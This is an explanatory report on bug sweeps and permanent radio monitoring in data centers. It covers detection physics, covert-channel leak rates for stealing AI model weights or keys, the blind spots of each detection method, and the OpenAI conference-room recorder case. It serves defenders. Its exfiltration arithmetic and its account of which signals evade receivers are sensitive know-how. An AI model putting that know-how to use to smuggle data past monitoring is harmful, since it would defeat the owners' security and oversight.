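# Radio monitoring and bug sweeps in large data centers

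## What a sweep looks for, and why a data hall differs from an office

Technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) is the practice of finding hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters, along with weaknesses that would let someone plant them. Most of the work consists of sweeps, which are time-limited inspections in which a trained team searches a room or floor with instruments and writes a report. The practice developed in embassies, government offices and boardrooms, where the information worth stealing was usually spoken.

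Data centers are a newer setting for bug sweeps. Their servers, thousands of computers stacked in tall metal racks, run day and night in rooms called data halls. Some halls hold the clusters that AI companies use to train their models. A foreign intelligence service might want those models, or the methods behind them, badly enough to hide hardware in the building or infect the machines. A sweep team would search for hidden hardware very differently than for infected machines.

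FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* describes how UK NACE, Britain's national authority for technical security, ordinarily sweeps a defined area to protect the conversations and data within it. Inspectors check that the area's boundaries are sound and that its users follow the rules, such as leaving mobile phones outside. They search furniture and equipment for hiding places and signs of disturbance. Then they look for anomalies in the electromagnetic and acoustic environment.

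Official definitions are broader. The US Department of Defense's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2014), an instruction that binds the armed services and defense agencies, applies the term to techniques against both surveillance technologies and "hazards", meaning any technical or physical conditions that could let information out. A server running malware that leaks data would count as a hazard. But the instruction defines TSCM equipment more narrowly, as equipment for identifying surveillance devices.

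### Implants, ordinary radios and unmodified machines

An implant is hardware that someone has secretly added to a building, a cable or a machine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, recounts the best-known case. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. The carving contained a passive listening device powered by a radio beam from outside. American intelligence found it only in 1952. An implant could enter a data center inside delivered equipment. The report warns that a capable adversary can modify equipment in transit without the manufacturer or the carrier knowing.

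An ordinary radio device can be a security risk even if nobody brought it in to spy. A contractor's phone, a smart speaker or a Wi-Fi access point that an employee set up for convenience could act as a microphone, camera or unmonitored network link. A phone can also receive data that someone else is leaking from a computer. Several of the techniques that *SmartAttack* (2025) surveys depend on a phone or sensor close to the leaking computer.

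A computer with no added hardware can also leak data. Malware varies something the machine already does, and the variation carries the data. This is a covert channel, which *SPECTER* (2026) defines as the use of a system's own mechanisms to transfer information in violation of security policy. Researchers have built covert channels out of heat, sound, light, magnetic fields, vibration and radio emissions. Most of this research concerns air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside. Someone still has to get the malware onto the computer and place a receiver within range.

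Purpose-built hardware generally sends data far faster than software can. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) compares a hidden modem on a power cable, which could send several million bits per second, with malware that varied a processor's power consumption and reached about a thousand.

The main tools cover these targets unevenly. Searchers can search by eye and hand and use radio receivers, which a team can carry in or a company can install permanently. A non-linear junction detector (NLJD) finds semiconductors, powered or not, by the harmonics they re-radiate. Host telemetry consists of a server's measurements of its own fan speed, disk activity, power and temperature. In principle, these tools cover the targets as follows.

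| Tool | Implant | Ordinary radio device | Unmodified computer with malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical search | Yes, if the searcher opens the right object | Yes | No, the hardware is genuine |
| Radio receiver | Only while the implant transmits | Only while the device transmits | Only if the channel uses radio and is strong enough at the receiver |
| NLJD | Yes in a wall or a chair, hardly inside a server | Yes, away from other electronics | No |
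| Host telemetry | Only if the implant alters a reading | Usually not | Yes, if the malware alters something the server measures |

A radio receiver cannot detect an implant that stores data for later collection or sends it out over the building's own cables, or a phone set to receive only. The cheapest way to find phones may be to search people at the entrance. NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, notes that searching and screening people could identify unauthorised devices as well as stop sensitive material from leaving. A covert channel created by malware is hard for a traditional team to find, because an inspector could take the server apart and see only the manufacturer's original components.

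### Decibels, noise and the ceiling on a channel

Radio powers vary so widely that engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). Ten dB is a factor of ten in power, 20 dB is a factor of a hundred, and −20 dB is one hundredth. A signal's bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies it occupies, in hertz (Hz). People who work with computer networks often use "bandwidth" to mean the number of bits per second, here called the rate.

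Every receiver picks up background noise, partly from its own circuits and partly from nearby equipment. The level of this noise is called the noise floor, and a simple measurement can't detect a signal below it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power, and it depends on the receiver and its location. A transmitter's signal may be well above the noise for a phone on top of the server but far below it for a sensor across the hall.

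The Shannon–Hartley theorem ties these quantities together:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information without error. B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels. If the bandwidth is 10,000 Hz and the signal and noise are equally strong, the SNR is 1, the logarithm is 1, and C is 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is only a hundredth as strong as the noise, which is −20 dB, the base-2 logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.0144, and C falls to roughly 144 bits per second.

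That number is small, but a signal well below the noise floor could still, in theory, transmit a 256-bit encryption key in less than two seconds. A wider channel can also compensate for a much weaker signal. MIRI calculates that a channel 1 gigahertz wide could carry about 1,000 bits per second with its signal 62 dB below the noise, or less than a millionth of the noise power.

The theorem gives a maximum data rate, and real covert channels may fall far short of it. Approaching that rate requires elaborate coding and a receiver set up for the expected pattern. Slow physical processes also have little bandwidth. A processor, for example, can't warm and cool thousands of times a second. The formula doesn't show whether a defender would notice the signal, because the attacker's and defender's receivers have different SNRs and only the attacker knows the code in advance.

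### What can leave at a given rate

How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, comes to 560 billion bits, which would take a little over three and a half years to send at 5 kilobits per second. MIRI uses this case to argue that a defender can tolerate a few kilobits per second of leakage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts frontier models in the terabytes and says their size helps the defender, since it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. One terabyte would take about 51 years to send at 5 kilobits per second.

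Compression weakens this argument. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, doesn't need the compressed model to run, only to be recoverable afterwards. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens (fragments of text). Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6 percent. If the same held for the 70-billion-parameter model, the transmission would take about six months instead of three and a half years.

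They also suggest that a model of that size might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would mean 16 days. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a working repaired model.

A longer transmission gives the defender more chances to detect it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detection per day, so that a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 1 percent, to take an illustrative figure, a theft lasting three and a half years would have about two chances in a million of succeeding. The chance would be about 15 percent for a theft lasting six months and 85 percent for one lasting 16 days. Their scenario involves a thief who hides data in ordinary network traffic, and the assumption of a fresh chance each day fits radio poorly. An instrument too insensitive to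 register a signal one day will also miss it the next, and an annual sweep can catch a 16-day transmission only if it takes place during those 16 days.

The size of the weights also supports a defense that doesn't depend on detection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting AI systems, calls for hardware that caps the outbound flow from the enclave where the weights sit, so that stealing them would take too long. For this to work, the model must be much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes. But that total has to include every way out, and a hidden transmitter bypasses a cap on the network cables, so a company that relies on caps still has a reason to care about radio.

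This calculation doesn't apply to smaller secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. They judge that a full set of weights is too large to send practically through a side channel (an unintended physical emission). They consider side channels more feasible for stealing insights, particularly by leaking the keys and credentials that protect the systems holding them.

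The table below works out the times, on the assumptions that a page of text takes 3,000 bytes and a line of code 40.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit/s | At 5 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | under a millisecond |
| One page of text | 24,000 | 7 hours | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of code | 16 million | 6 months | 53 minutes | 16 seconds |
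| 70-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits each | 80 billion | 2,600 years | 6 months | 22 hours |
| The same model at one byte each | 560 billion | 18,000 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 51 years | 3 months |

So no single leak rate is safe to ignore in every setting. MIRI's tolerance of a few kilobits per second makes sense for inspectors checking that a data center's owner isn't running large hidden computations in breach of an international agreement on AI. A company guarding its keys can't tolerate that much, because a leak of even one bit per second can give away a key within minutes. A thief who has the key still needs the encrypted file or a connection to the system the key unlocks, and ordinary network security can block access to both.

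### From the meeting room to the data hall

A meeting room suits a sweep because it has little sound or radio noise and contains few electronic objects. The team can list them all, unplug them and remove any it doesn't trust. The team is protecting speech, which a bug can pick up only while people are talking. In FCDO Services' *Detecting hidden cameras at work*, UK NACE recommends that organisations control the spaces where sensitive conversations take place, such as a boardroom. A team can search such a room in the morning, then keep phones out and have somebody watch the door until the meeting ends.

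Almost none of this carries over to a data hall. Fans make the hall loud, and the servers add radio noise from memory clocks and from currents on their circuit boards. An NLJD responds to any rack because the servers are full of semiconductors. Power is always on, and inspecting the inside of a server means taking it out of service and losing computing time. FCDO Services' *What to do if you suspect your organisation is being targeted* tells staff to watch for physical changes in the workplace, which are the simplest warning sign. That sign is of little use in a data hall, because technicians routinely replace drives, move cables and bring in new machines.

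A data hall also holds sensitive data at all hours, so a sweep can't be scheduled for a time when there is nothing to steal, as it can in an office before a confidential meeting. A thief doesn't need a microphone, because the machine that stores the data can also transmit it.

A data hall is in some ways easier to sweep than an office. Few people need to work there, and none of them needs a personal phone to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose banning Wi-Fi and outside devices from the most sensitive areas, which would make any Wi-Fi or phone signal from inside the room suspect. The servers are largely alike, so an inspector can compare a doubtful one with the others. Unlike office furniture, they also have built-in sensors that monitor their condition.

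Researchers at AI companies explain many of their best ideas aloud and draw them on whiteboards in ordinary offices, so a conventional sweep of the conference room may protect more of those ideas than any instrument in the data hall. At the fourth of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add shielding for key servers and training clusters, and radio sensors to detect "unusual emissions or covert radios". That level is meant to defend against an attacker with roughly a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. Some of the conventional cybersecurity experts they consulted doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. Only one of the 20 participants was a specialist in radio attacks.

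## The case for periodic sweeps by a trained team

Defenders of sweeps point out that a radio receiver can't pick up some devices, such as a recorder that stores speech, a microphone on a spare telephone wire or a transmitter that stays off until an important meeting. A trained team might find these by opening wall sockets, measuring wires or noticing fresh paint around a screw.

A sweep also combines tests that detect different physical properties, so one test can often find a device that another misses. A bug without a radio needs a wire or someone to come and collect it, and one without a battery has to draw power from the building or from a beam outside. Even a well-designed bug is a physical object that someone can see by taking the furniture apart. This argument doesn't apply to malware on an unmodified server, which adds no object to find.

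### The quiet tests

Secrecy starts before the team arrives. Under the Department of Defense instruction, whoever wants a sweep must request it over secure communications from outside the area, and must follow a spoken request with a written one within 24 hours. A request made inside the room could warn the eavesdropper, who might then switch off or remove the device. The team studies floor plans and earlier reports, and lists the radios that belong in the building. It begins with tests that an eavesdropper is unlikely to notice.

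On site, the team starts with the radio survey, while the room still seems to be in ordinary use. An operator records the power received at each frequency and compares the result with a recording from outside or from another part of the building. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 2 meters away is 10,000 times (40 dB) stronger than an identical one 200 meters away. A signal that grows much stronger as the operator crosses the room probably has a source close by, since the signal from a broadcast station several kilometers away is about equally strong throughout the room. The team may also play music or talk, in case a device transmits only when it detects sound.

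The team then checks the wires. A bug can draw power from the mains and send audio back along the same wires, at frequencies far above the supply's 50 or 60 Hz. A filter removes the supply frequency so that the team can examine what remains. On telephone and network cables, the team checks for unexpected voltages and loads. It can also use a time-domain reflectometer, which sends a short pulse down the cable and times any echoes from splices or added components. Pulses in copper cable typically travel at about 200 million meters per second, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds has made a 20-meter round trip from a point 10 meters away. Old repairs also produce echoes, so someone still has to inspect the cable at that point.

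The team then uses a thermal camera. Electronics running inside a wall warm the plaster in front of them, and the camera can show differences of a fraction of a degree. It works best once the room has settled at an even temperature. A device that is off or uses very little power leaves no warm patch.

### The non-linear junction detector

The team waits until then to use the NLJD, which can find electronics that are switched off, unpowered or broken. The detector transmits a radio signal at one frequency and listens at two and three times that frequency, the second and third harmonics. One that transmits at 2.4 GHz, for example, listens at 4.8 and 7.2 GHz. Most objects reflect the signal only at its original frequency, but semiconductors also send some of it back at the harmonics.

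The reason lies in how current responds to voltage. In a plain piece of metal, doubling the voltage doubles the current. In a semiconductor junction, the meeting of two differently treated regions inside a diode or a chip, the relation is curved. For small signals it is roughly

i = a₁v + a₂v² + a₃v³

where i is the current, v is the voltage that the radio wave induces, and the three coefficients describe the junction. If v is a pure wave at frequency f, squaring it produces a component at 2f, because cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x. Cubing it produces a component at 3f, because cos³x = ¾ cos x + ¼ cos 3x. These currents radiate, and the detector picks them up.

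Comparing the second and third harmonics helps operators distinguish a bug from a rusty nail. A semiconductor junction conducts easily in one direction and hardly at all in the other, which makes a₂ large and the second harmonic strong. Corroded metal can also form a junction, where a film of oxide separates two pieces of metal, but reversing the voltage across it reverses the current and leaves its size almost unchanged. Since v² is positive in both directions, a₂ must be close to zero, and the third harmonic dominates. Real joints aren't perfectly symmetrical, so the readings can mislead. Operators therefore tap the surface, which makes the reading from a loose rusty contact jump while the reading from a soldered chip stays steady.

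A non-linear junction detector has a short range. The power reaching a junction falls with the square of the distance, and the power the junction re-emits at the second harmonic rises with the square of the power it receives, so the re-emitted power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The signal weakens with the square of the distance again on its way back to the antenna. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the returned signal by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, so the operator has to pass the antenna slowly over every surface at close range.

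This is why the team uses the instrument late in the sequence. It transmits, which could alert anyone monitoring the room and would interfere with the team's radio survey. It also responds to every phone, laptop and clock, so the team has to remove them first, making it obvious that the room is not in normal use. Clearing out the electronics takes minutes in a meeting room but is impossible in a data hall, because the servers have to stay.

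### Opening things up

Searchers start the physical search with a list of places to open, based on the earlier tests. They take covers off sockets and light fittings, lift ceiling tiles, look inside furniture and X-ray objects they can't dismantle. They compare what they find with photographs from the last visit, or with an identical object they trust. This can catch hardware that looks ordinary, such as the Soviet implants that American inspectors found in embassy typewriters in 1984 during Project GUNMAN.

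Searchers who find a device should first leave it alone. Under the Department of Defense instruction, staff must secure the area but keep up a normal working environment, so that the foreign intelligence service doesn't learn of the discovery. They must discuss it somewhere else and record everyone who knows about it and the date each person heard. Counterintelligence officers then consider whether to exploit the device, for instance to learn who is responsible for it.

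The written report covers weaknesses as well as devices. American military teams have 30 business days to deliver it, and the recipient has 90 more to fix the problems, accept the risk or dispute the findings. The rules therefore allow a gap in a wall to go without a formal response for 120 business days, or nearly six months. When suspicious items need laboratory work, the National Security Agency aims to provide a preliminary analysis within 10 business days and a final one within 60.

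### Who may sweep, and when

The best-known American rule on sweeps is control RA-6 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal information systems. Open Security Architecture's *RA-06 Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Survey* reproduces its text. The control is a single sentence in which the organisation fills in the places to survey and either a frequency or the events that should prompt a survey. The accompanying guidance calls for visual, electronic and physical examinations, inside and outside the facility, by "qualified personnel", but doesn't define "qualified". NIST also leaves RA-6 out of its baselines, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from, even the one for high-impact systems, so an agency can meet its baseline without ever ordering a sweep.

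The Department of Defense is much stricter about who does the work, and it allows only approved organisations to own the equipment. Practitioners, the senior grade of TSCM staff, must complete a course at the government's Interagency Training Center and at least 40 hours of further training each fiscal year. They must also hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Technicians need at least a Secret clearance and work under a practitioner.

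The instruction sets no interval between sweeps, and a facility doesn't automatically get a repeat visit. Program managers rank requests by need and threat, and recommend a technical threat analysis to decide whether a sweep is warranted. The department seems to treat trained teams as a scarce resource to be sent where an adversary is likely to be. This is sensible, but it is a weaker commitment than a yearly sweep.

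One of its provisions, directly relevant to data centers, requires heads of defense organisations to let practitioners and their equipment onto information systems and networks. They must also give properly trained practitioners full administrator privileges on the systems involved. This allows a sweep to cover those systems and networks as well as walls and furniture. A company that copied the rule would be giving visitors the access a spy would want, so it would have to vet and supervise them closely.

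The Air Force has only one organisation on the approved list, its investigative and counterintelligence agency, the Office of Special Investigations. The Army has three and the Navy two. The department's conditions on training, threat analysis and repeat visits apply to the Air Force's program as they do to the others. Air Force teams also support the headquarters of five combatant commands and of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks and computing for the whole department.

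Britain's government service is less specific in public. FCDO Services promises qualified staff, and its reports include recommendations for bringing a facility up to Cabinet Office standards. Its public description gives no interval between sweeps and no list of events that would trigger one. A private AI company isn't a defense department component, and in the United States it would normally hire a commercial team. It would have to decide for itself how often to call that team in and what counts as qualified.

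### The Great Seal bug

The listening device in the carved Great Seal is evidence for both sides of the argument over periodic sweeps. It hung in the study of the ambassador's Moscow residence for seven years, under four ambassadors. It contained a small metal cavity with an antenna and a very thin membrane. When Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at the house, the cavity reflected some of it. Voices in the study moved the membrane, which changed the cavity's electrical properties and therefore the reflection. A receiver outside could turn those changes back into speech.

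The device had no battery or wires and transmitted nothing when the beam was off, so searchers had very little to measure. Even an NLJD, which had not yet been invented, would have had little to detect, because the bug contained no semiconductors. Defenders of sweeps can fairly point out that people eventually found it by searching. In 1952 the ambassador, George Kennan, dictated an old diplomatic report in his study so that the Soviet operators would think there was something worth hearing and switch on the beam. A technician with a receiver traced the signal to the wall behind the carving, and then to the carving itself.

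Taking seven years to find the bug is a poor record, though. Technicians had checked the house before and found nothing, probably because the beam was off while they worked. The first warning came in 1951, when a British radio operator in Moscow happened to overhear American voices on the air, which is closer to permanent monitoring than to a scheduled search. The 1952 sweep succeeded because the technicians, unlike those on a routine visit, had a reason to believe that a bug existed and a way to make it transmit.

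### The recorder at OpenAI

On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI personnel found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that the recorder had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room for leadership meetings on research and product plans. They also used it for briefings with government officials, according to the FBI's affidavit, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

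Public accounts are clearer about how OpenAI traced the listening device than about how it found it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives no reason why anyone looked behind the television. The discovery may have come from a sweep, a tip or a technician fixing the screen, so without knowing which, it can't be counted as a success for scheduled sweeps. After finding the device, OpenAI used its own AI models to investigate its origin. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, who wasn't authorized to use the room, near it about six times in September. The company then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI alleges filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. This is similar to the military procedure of keeping the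 room normal and waiting to see who comes back.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, and that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

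On November 24 a magistrate judge approved the former OpenAI engineer's release on a $1 million bond, with electronic monitoring at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. The defense had argued that prosecutors acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Prosecutors replied that he might flee and that the investigation was not finished. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly took model weights, source code or customer data.

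The recorder's hiding place matters more to the argument about sweeps than the motive for hiding it. A thermal camera would have shown a warm television, and an NLJD would have responded to the television's own chips. A radio survey would have worked only if the recorder was transmitting, and the published facts don't establish whether it could. Nzyme (2026), which makes software that continuously watches for suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, argued that its system would have caught the recorder very early, but admitted it was speculating about what the device was. Looking behind the television would have worked whether or not the recorder was transmitting. That supports the traditional reliance on physical search, although it didn't require a specialist.

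### The day after

The case also illustrates the main objection to sweeps, which is that a clean result applies only to the day of the sweep. The recorder was in place for about two days before staff found it. A team visiting once a quarter, on a day chosen at random, would have had roughly a 2 percent chance of arriving while it was there.

For longer-lived devices, the delay depends on both the interval and the quality of the search. Suppose sweeps take place every T months, an intruder plants a device at a random time, and each sweep has a probability q of finding it. The device then survives for an average of

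T × (1/q − ½)

months. With annual sweeps that never miss, the average is six months. If each sweep has an even chance of success, it is 18 months. If the chance is one in ten, it is nine and a half years, somewhat longer than the Great Seal bug lasted. The formula is generous to sweeps, because it treats each one as a fresh chance. A team that repeats the same tests will often repeat the same miss.

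Defenders of sweeps accept the arithmetic but argue that a sweep has lasting benefits. Part of the team's job is to find weaknesses that somebody could use later, and a repaired wall or a new lock keeps working after the team leaves. An inspector who visited OpenAI's executive meeting room in August might have noted that it had no camera. Sweeps also needn't happen at regular intervals. RA-6 lets an organisation order a survey after an event such as building work, a break-in or the departure of an employee with access. If only the team knows the dates, a spy can't simply remove a device for the day and put it back.

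Supporters of periodic sweeps have a stronger reply, which is that sweeps were always meant to be combined with control over what enters the room. Once a team has cleared a room, guards and entry rules keep it clear, so only what has come in since needs checking. This works well for a room with four chairs and a table. In a data hall, it means inspecting every delivered drive, cable and server, which is a much larger job than sweeping the room.

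Even a company that prefers permanent receivers needs somebody to search for bugs before it records a baseline, the record of normal signals against which the system compares each day's signals. If a bug is already transmitting when the company records the baseline, the system treats its signal as normal. The Department of Defense allows commanders to install such monitoring equipment to supplement TSCM support, but they must agree on a plan for it with the managers who run the sweeps.

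## The case for permanent radio monitoring

A bug that transmits for a tenth of a second each day, or only on a remote command, will almost certainly be silent while a sweep team is in the room. Supporters of permanent monitoring conclude that receivers must be installed permanently. US agencies call such an installation an in-place monitoring system. It consists of fixed receivers, often in the ceiling, and a computer that checks their signals around the clock.

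*In-Building Security*, published by CRFS, a company that makes receivers for permanent monitoring, calculates that a handheld detector used for 10 minutes a day is 144 times less likely to detect a bug than an equally good receiver that runs continuously, because it covers only 10 of the day's 1,440 minutes. This ratio is correct for one brief transmission at a random moment. It overstates the advantage of permanent monitoring for a bug that transmits all day, which either method could find on the first day, and understates it for a bug that is off whenever the sweep team visits.

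CRFS says that handheld detectors are generally more than 10 dB less sensitive than its own receivers. But a person can carry a detector closer to the source, and in open air, moving from 3 meters away to 30 centimeters makes the received signal 20 dB stronger. The stronger argument for fixed receivers is that they monitor continuously, which is especially useful in a data hall because it holds sensitive data at all hours. CRFS's *Technical surveillance countermeasures* calls traditional methods "impotent" when used alone. This is an overstatement because its examples are all ways of hiding a radio signal, and a searcher can find a device without detecting its signal.

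### From antenna to alert

An antenna turns passing radio waves into a small voltage. No single antenna works well at every frequency, so a system that covers a wide range needs several. A tuner selects one slice of the spectrum and shifts it to lower frequencies, where a converter can turn the voltage into numbers. The width of that slice is the receiver's instantaneous bandwidth. CRFS's *RFeye Guard*, the page for the company's in-building system, lists an instantaneous bandwidth of 100 MHz and a total range of up to 40 GHz, which means that a receiver with the full range covers one four-hundredth of it at any moment.

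A Fourier transform then splits the stream of numbers into its component frequencies and gives the power at each. If the converter takes f samples per second and each transform uses N of them, then

frequency step = f / N and duration = N / f

A receiver takes longer to separate frequencies in finer steps. Berkeley Nucleonics' *Wide-area spectrum monitoring with automated classification* (2026), a technical paper from an instrument maker, describes a receiver that takes 125 million samples per second. With 4,096 samples per transform, it separates frequencies about 30.5 kHz apart, and each transform covers about 33 microseconds of signal.

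The computer compares the result with the baseline, allowing for how much the power at each frequency normally varies. Banning wireless devices from a data hall makes this comparison easier, but the baseline will still include signals that leak in from phone masts and neighboring buildings and, in some data centers, signals from wireless temperature sensors. *Next-Generation Radio-Frequency Monitoring in Secure Environments* (Nguyen, Laird and Gross, 2023), an article in the US National Security Agency's journal, notes that even secure government facilities may admit hearing aids and insulin pumps.

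The baseline also has to change when a building gains legitimate radio systems, as the analyst Dean Bubley argues in CRFS's *In-building enterprise RF monitoring*. A person should approve those changes, because a baseline that updates itself could come to include a bug that transmits regularly. A new continuous signal can also be hard to detect in a band that already contains several. *SAIFE* (2018) found this by adding artificial signals to recordings and testing software that learns what a band normally looks like.

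Software then tries to classify signals that depart from the baseline, using features such as bandwidth, duration and timing. Berkeley Nucleonics warns that a classifier trained on a fixed list of signal types will assign an unfamiliar signal to one of them with high confidence. It also says such models are about 95 percent accurate on synthetic data but substantially less accurate on real signals. An expert may therefore need the original samples. Storing them continuously would take 1.8 terabytes an hour for a single 100 MHz slice, so a practical system saves them only when it detects a signal it can't identify.

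If the signal follows a public standard such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, the software can decode part of it, read the device's address and check it against a list of approved devices. Products that specialize in this are called wireless intrusion detection systems. Brett Walkenhorst, chief technology officer of the vendor Bastille, claims in Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024) that decoding detects devices with zero false alarms, because only a wireless device could have sent the packet. But the packet may have come from a phone on the other side of the wall, so a guard could still search for a device that isn't in the monitored area. Decoding also can't identify a custom transmitter that follows no public standard.

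Finally, the system estimates where the signal came from and alerts a guard. CRFS says its software can also trigger cameras, which might show who was near the device when it transmitted.

### Locating a transmitter among metal racks

One way to locate a transmitter is by received power. If P₁ is the power in decibels at 1 meter, the power at d meters is roughly

P = P₁ − 10n log₁₀ d

where n is 2 in open air and usually different indoors. A single receiver can't distinguish a weak transmitter nearby from a strong one far away, but several receivers can compare their readings. If the signal is 6 dB stronger at receiver A than at receiver B, the transmitter is about twice as far from B as from A. Comparisons with more receivers narrow down the position. CRFS uses this method.

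Receivers can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal arrives at each of them. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters per nanosecond, so a signal that reaches receiver A 10 nanoseconds before receiver B comes from a point 3 meters closer to A. All such points lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. This method doesn't depend on signal strength, but the receivers' clocks must agree to within a few nanoseconds. It also works better with signals that have a wide bandwidth. A 20 MHz Wi-Fi signal takes about 50 nanoseconds to change appreciably, and radio waves travel 15 meters in that time, which gives a rough measure of the method's precision. Careful processing of a strong signal can locate the transmitter much more precisely than that.

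Metal racks can cause errors in both methods. Reflected waves arrive by different routes and can reinforce or cancel one another. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimeters, so moving a transmitter by the width of a hand can change the received power by 10 dB or more. Under the open-air formula, a 10 dB loss makes a transmitter 5 meters away appear to be 16 meters away. The racks may also block the direct path, so the strongest signal arrives around the end of an aisle. The system might then send the guard there, or to the wrong row.

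Reflections make timing difficult because they arrive late. A signal's delay spread measures how much reflections spread it out in time. *A low Complexity Wireless Gigabit Ethernet IFoF 60 GHz H/W Platform* (2009) gives delay spreads of 2.7 to 12.7 nanoseconds for models of indoor links at 60 GHz, equivalent to 0.8 to 3.8 meters of travel. In *60 GHz Wireless Link Within Metal Enclosures*, Khademi, Chepuri and colleagues (2013) measured a closed metal cabinet at the same frequency and found a much larger delay spread than in conventional indoor settings. These results don't transfer directly to phones in a data hall, because the hall is not a sealed cabinet and phones mostly use lower frequencies. But they suggest that the location error measured in an office would underestimate the error in a hall full of racks.

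*From Zone-Level Alerts to Real-Time Precision* (2025), from the vendor Bastille, says that older in-place systems can trace a signal only to a floor, a wing or a cluster of rooms, while Bastille's own product locates it to within 1 to 3 meters. The company's *Wireless Airspace Cybersecurity for AI Data Centers* advertises alerts "down to the specific rack or cage". A typical rack is about 0.6 meters wide, so an error of 1 to 3 meters in either direction leaves roughly 3 to 10 racks in the same row as possible sources, plus any across the aisle.

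An operator could improve on this by carrying a test transmitter from rack to rack and recording the power at each receiver. Technicians would have to repeat the measurements after moving a lot of equipment. CRFS recommends a handheld detector for the last step, so an operator with permanent monitoring still needs someone who can search with one.

### The chance of catching a short burst

Probability of intercept is the chance that a receiver is tuned to the right frequency while a signal is on the air. *Mode Selection and Target Classification in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023) describes it as an overlap in time, frequency and space. *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023) explains that the overlap in time is certain if the transmitter never stops, and the overlap in frequency is certain if the receiver covers every frequency the transmitter uses. Neither overlap is certain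 when a receiver scans for short bursts.

CRFS says that RFeye Guard scans at almost 400 GHz per second and is "designed to provide a 100% probability of intercept". At 400 GHz per second, a scan of 40 GHz takes 0.1 seconds, so the receiver returns to each frequency ten times a second. A slice 100 MHz wide passes over any one frequency in 0.25 milliseconds. If a burst starts at a random time, the chance of catching it is

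p = (burst length + time on frequency) / time between returns

up to a maximum of 1. For a 10-millisecond burst this is (10 + 0.25)/100, or about one in ten.

The receiver is more likely to catch a transmitter that sends repeated bursts. If the bursts come at unrelated times, the chance of catching at least one of k bursts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of catching a single burst. For 10-millisecond bursts, that is 66 percent after 10 bursts and 99 percent after 43. The table gives the results for other burst lengths, and for a receiver that scans only 6 GHz of spectrum at the same speed. Its figures hold only if every burst is strong enough for the receiver to detect.

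| Burst length | 40 GHz scan: chance of catching one burst | 40 GHz scan: bursts for about 99% | 6 GHz scan: chance of catching one burst | 6 GHz scan: bursts for about 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.35% | 1,300 | 2.3% | 200 |
| 1 ms | 1.25% | 370 | 8.3% | 53 |
| 10 ms | 10% | 43 | 68% | 4 |
| 50 ms | 50% | 7 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 ms | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

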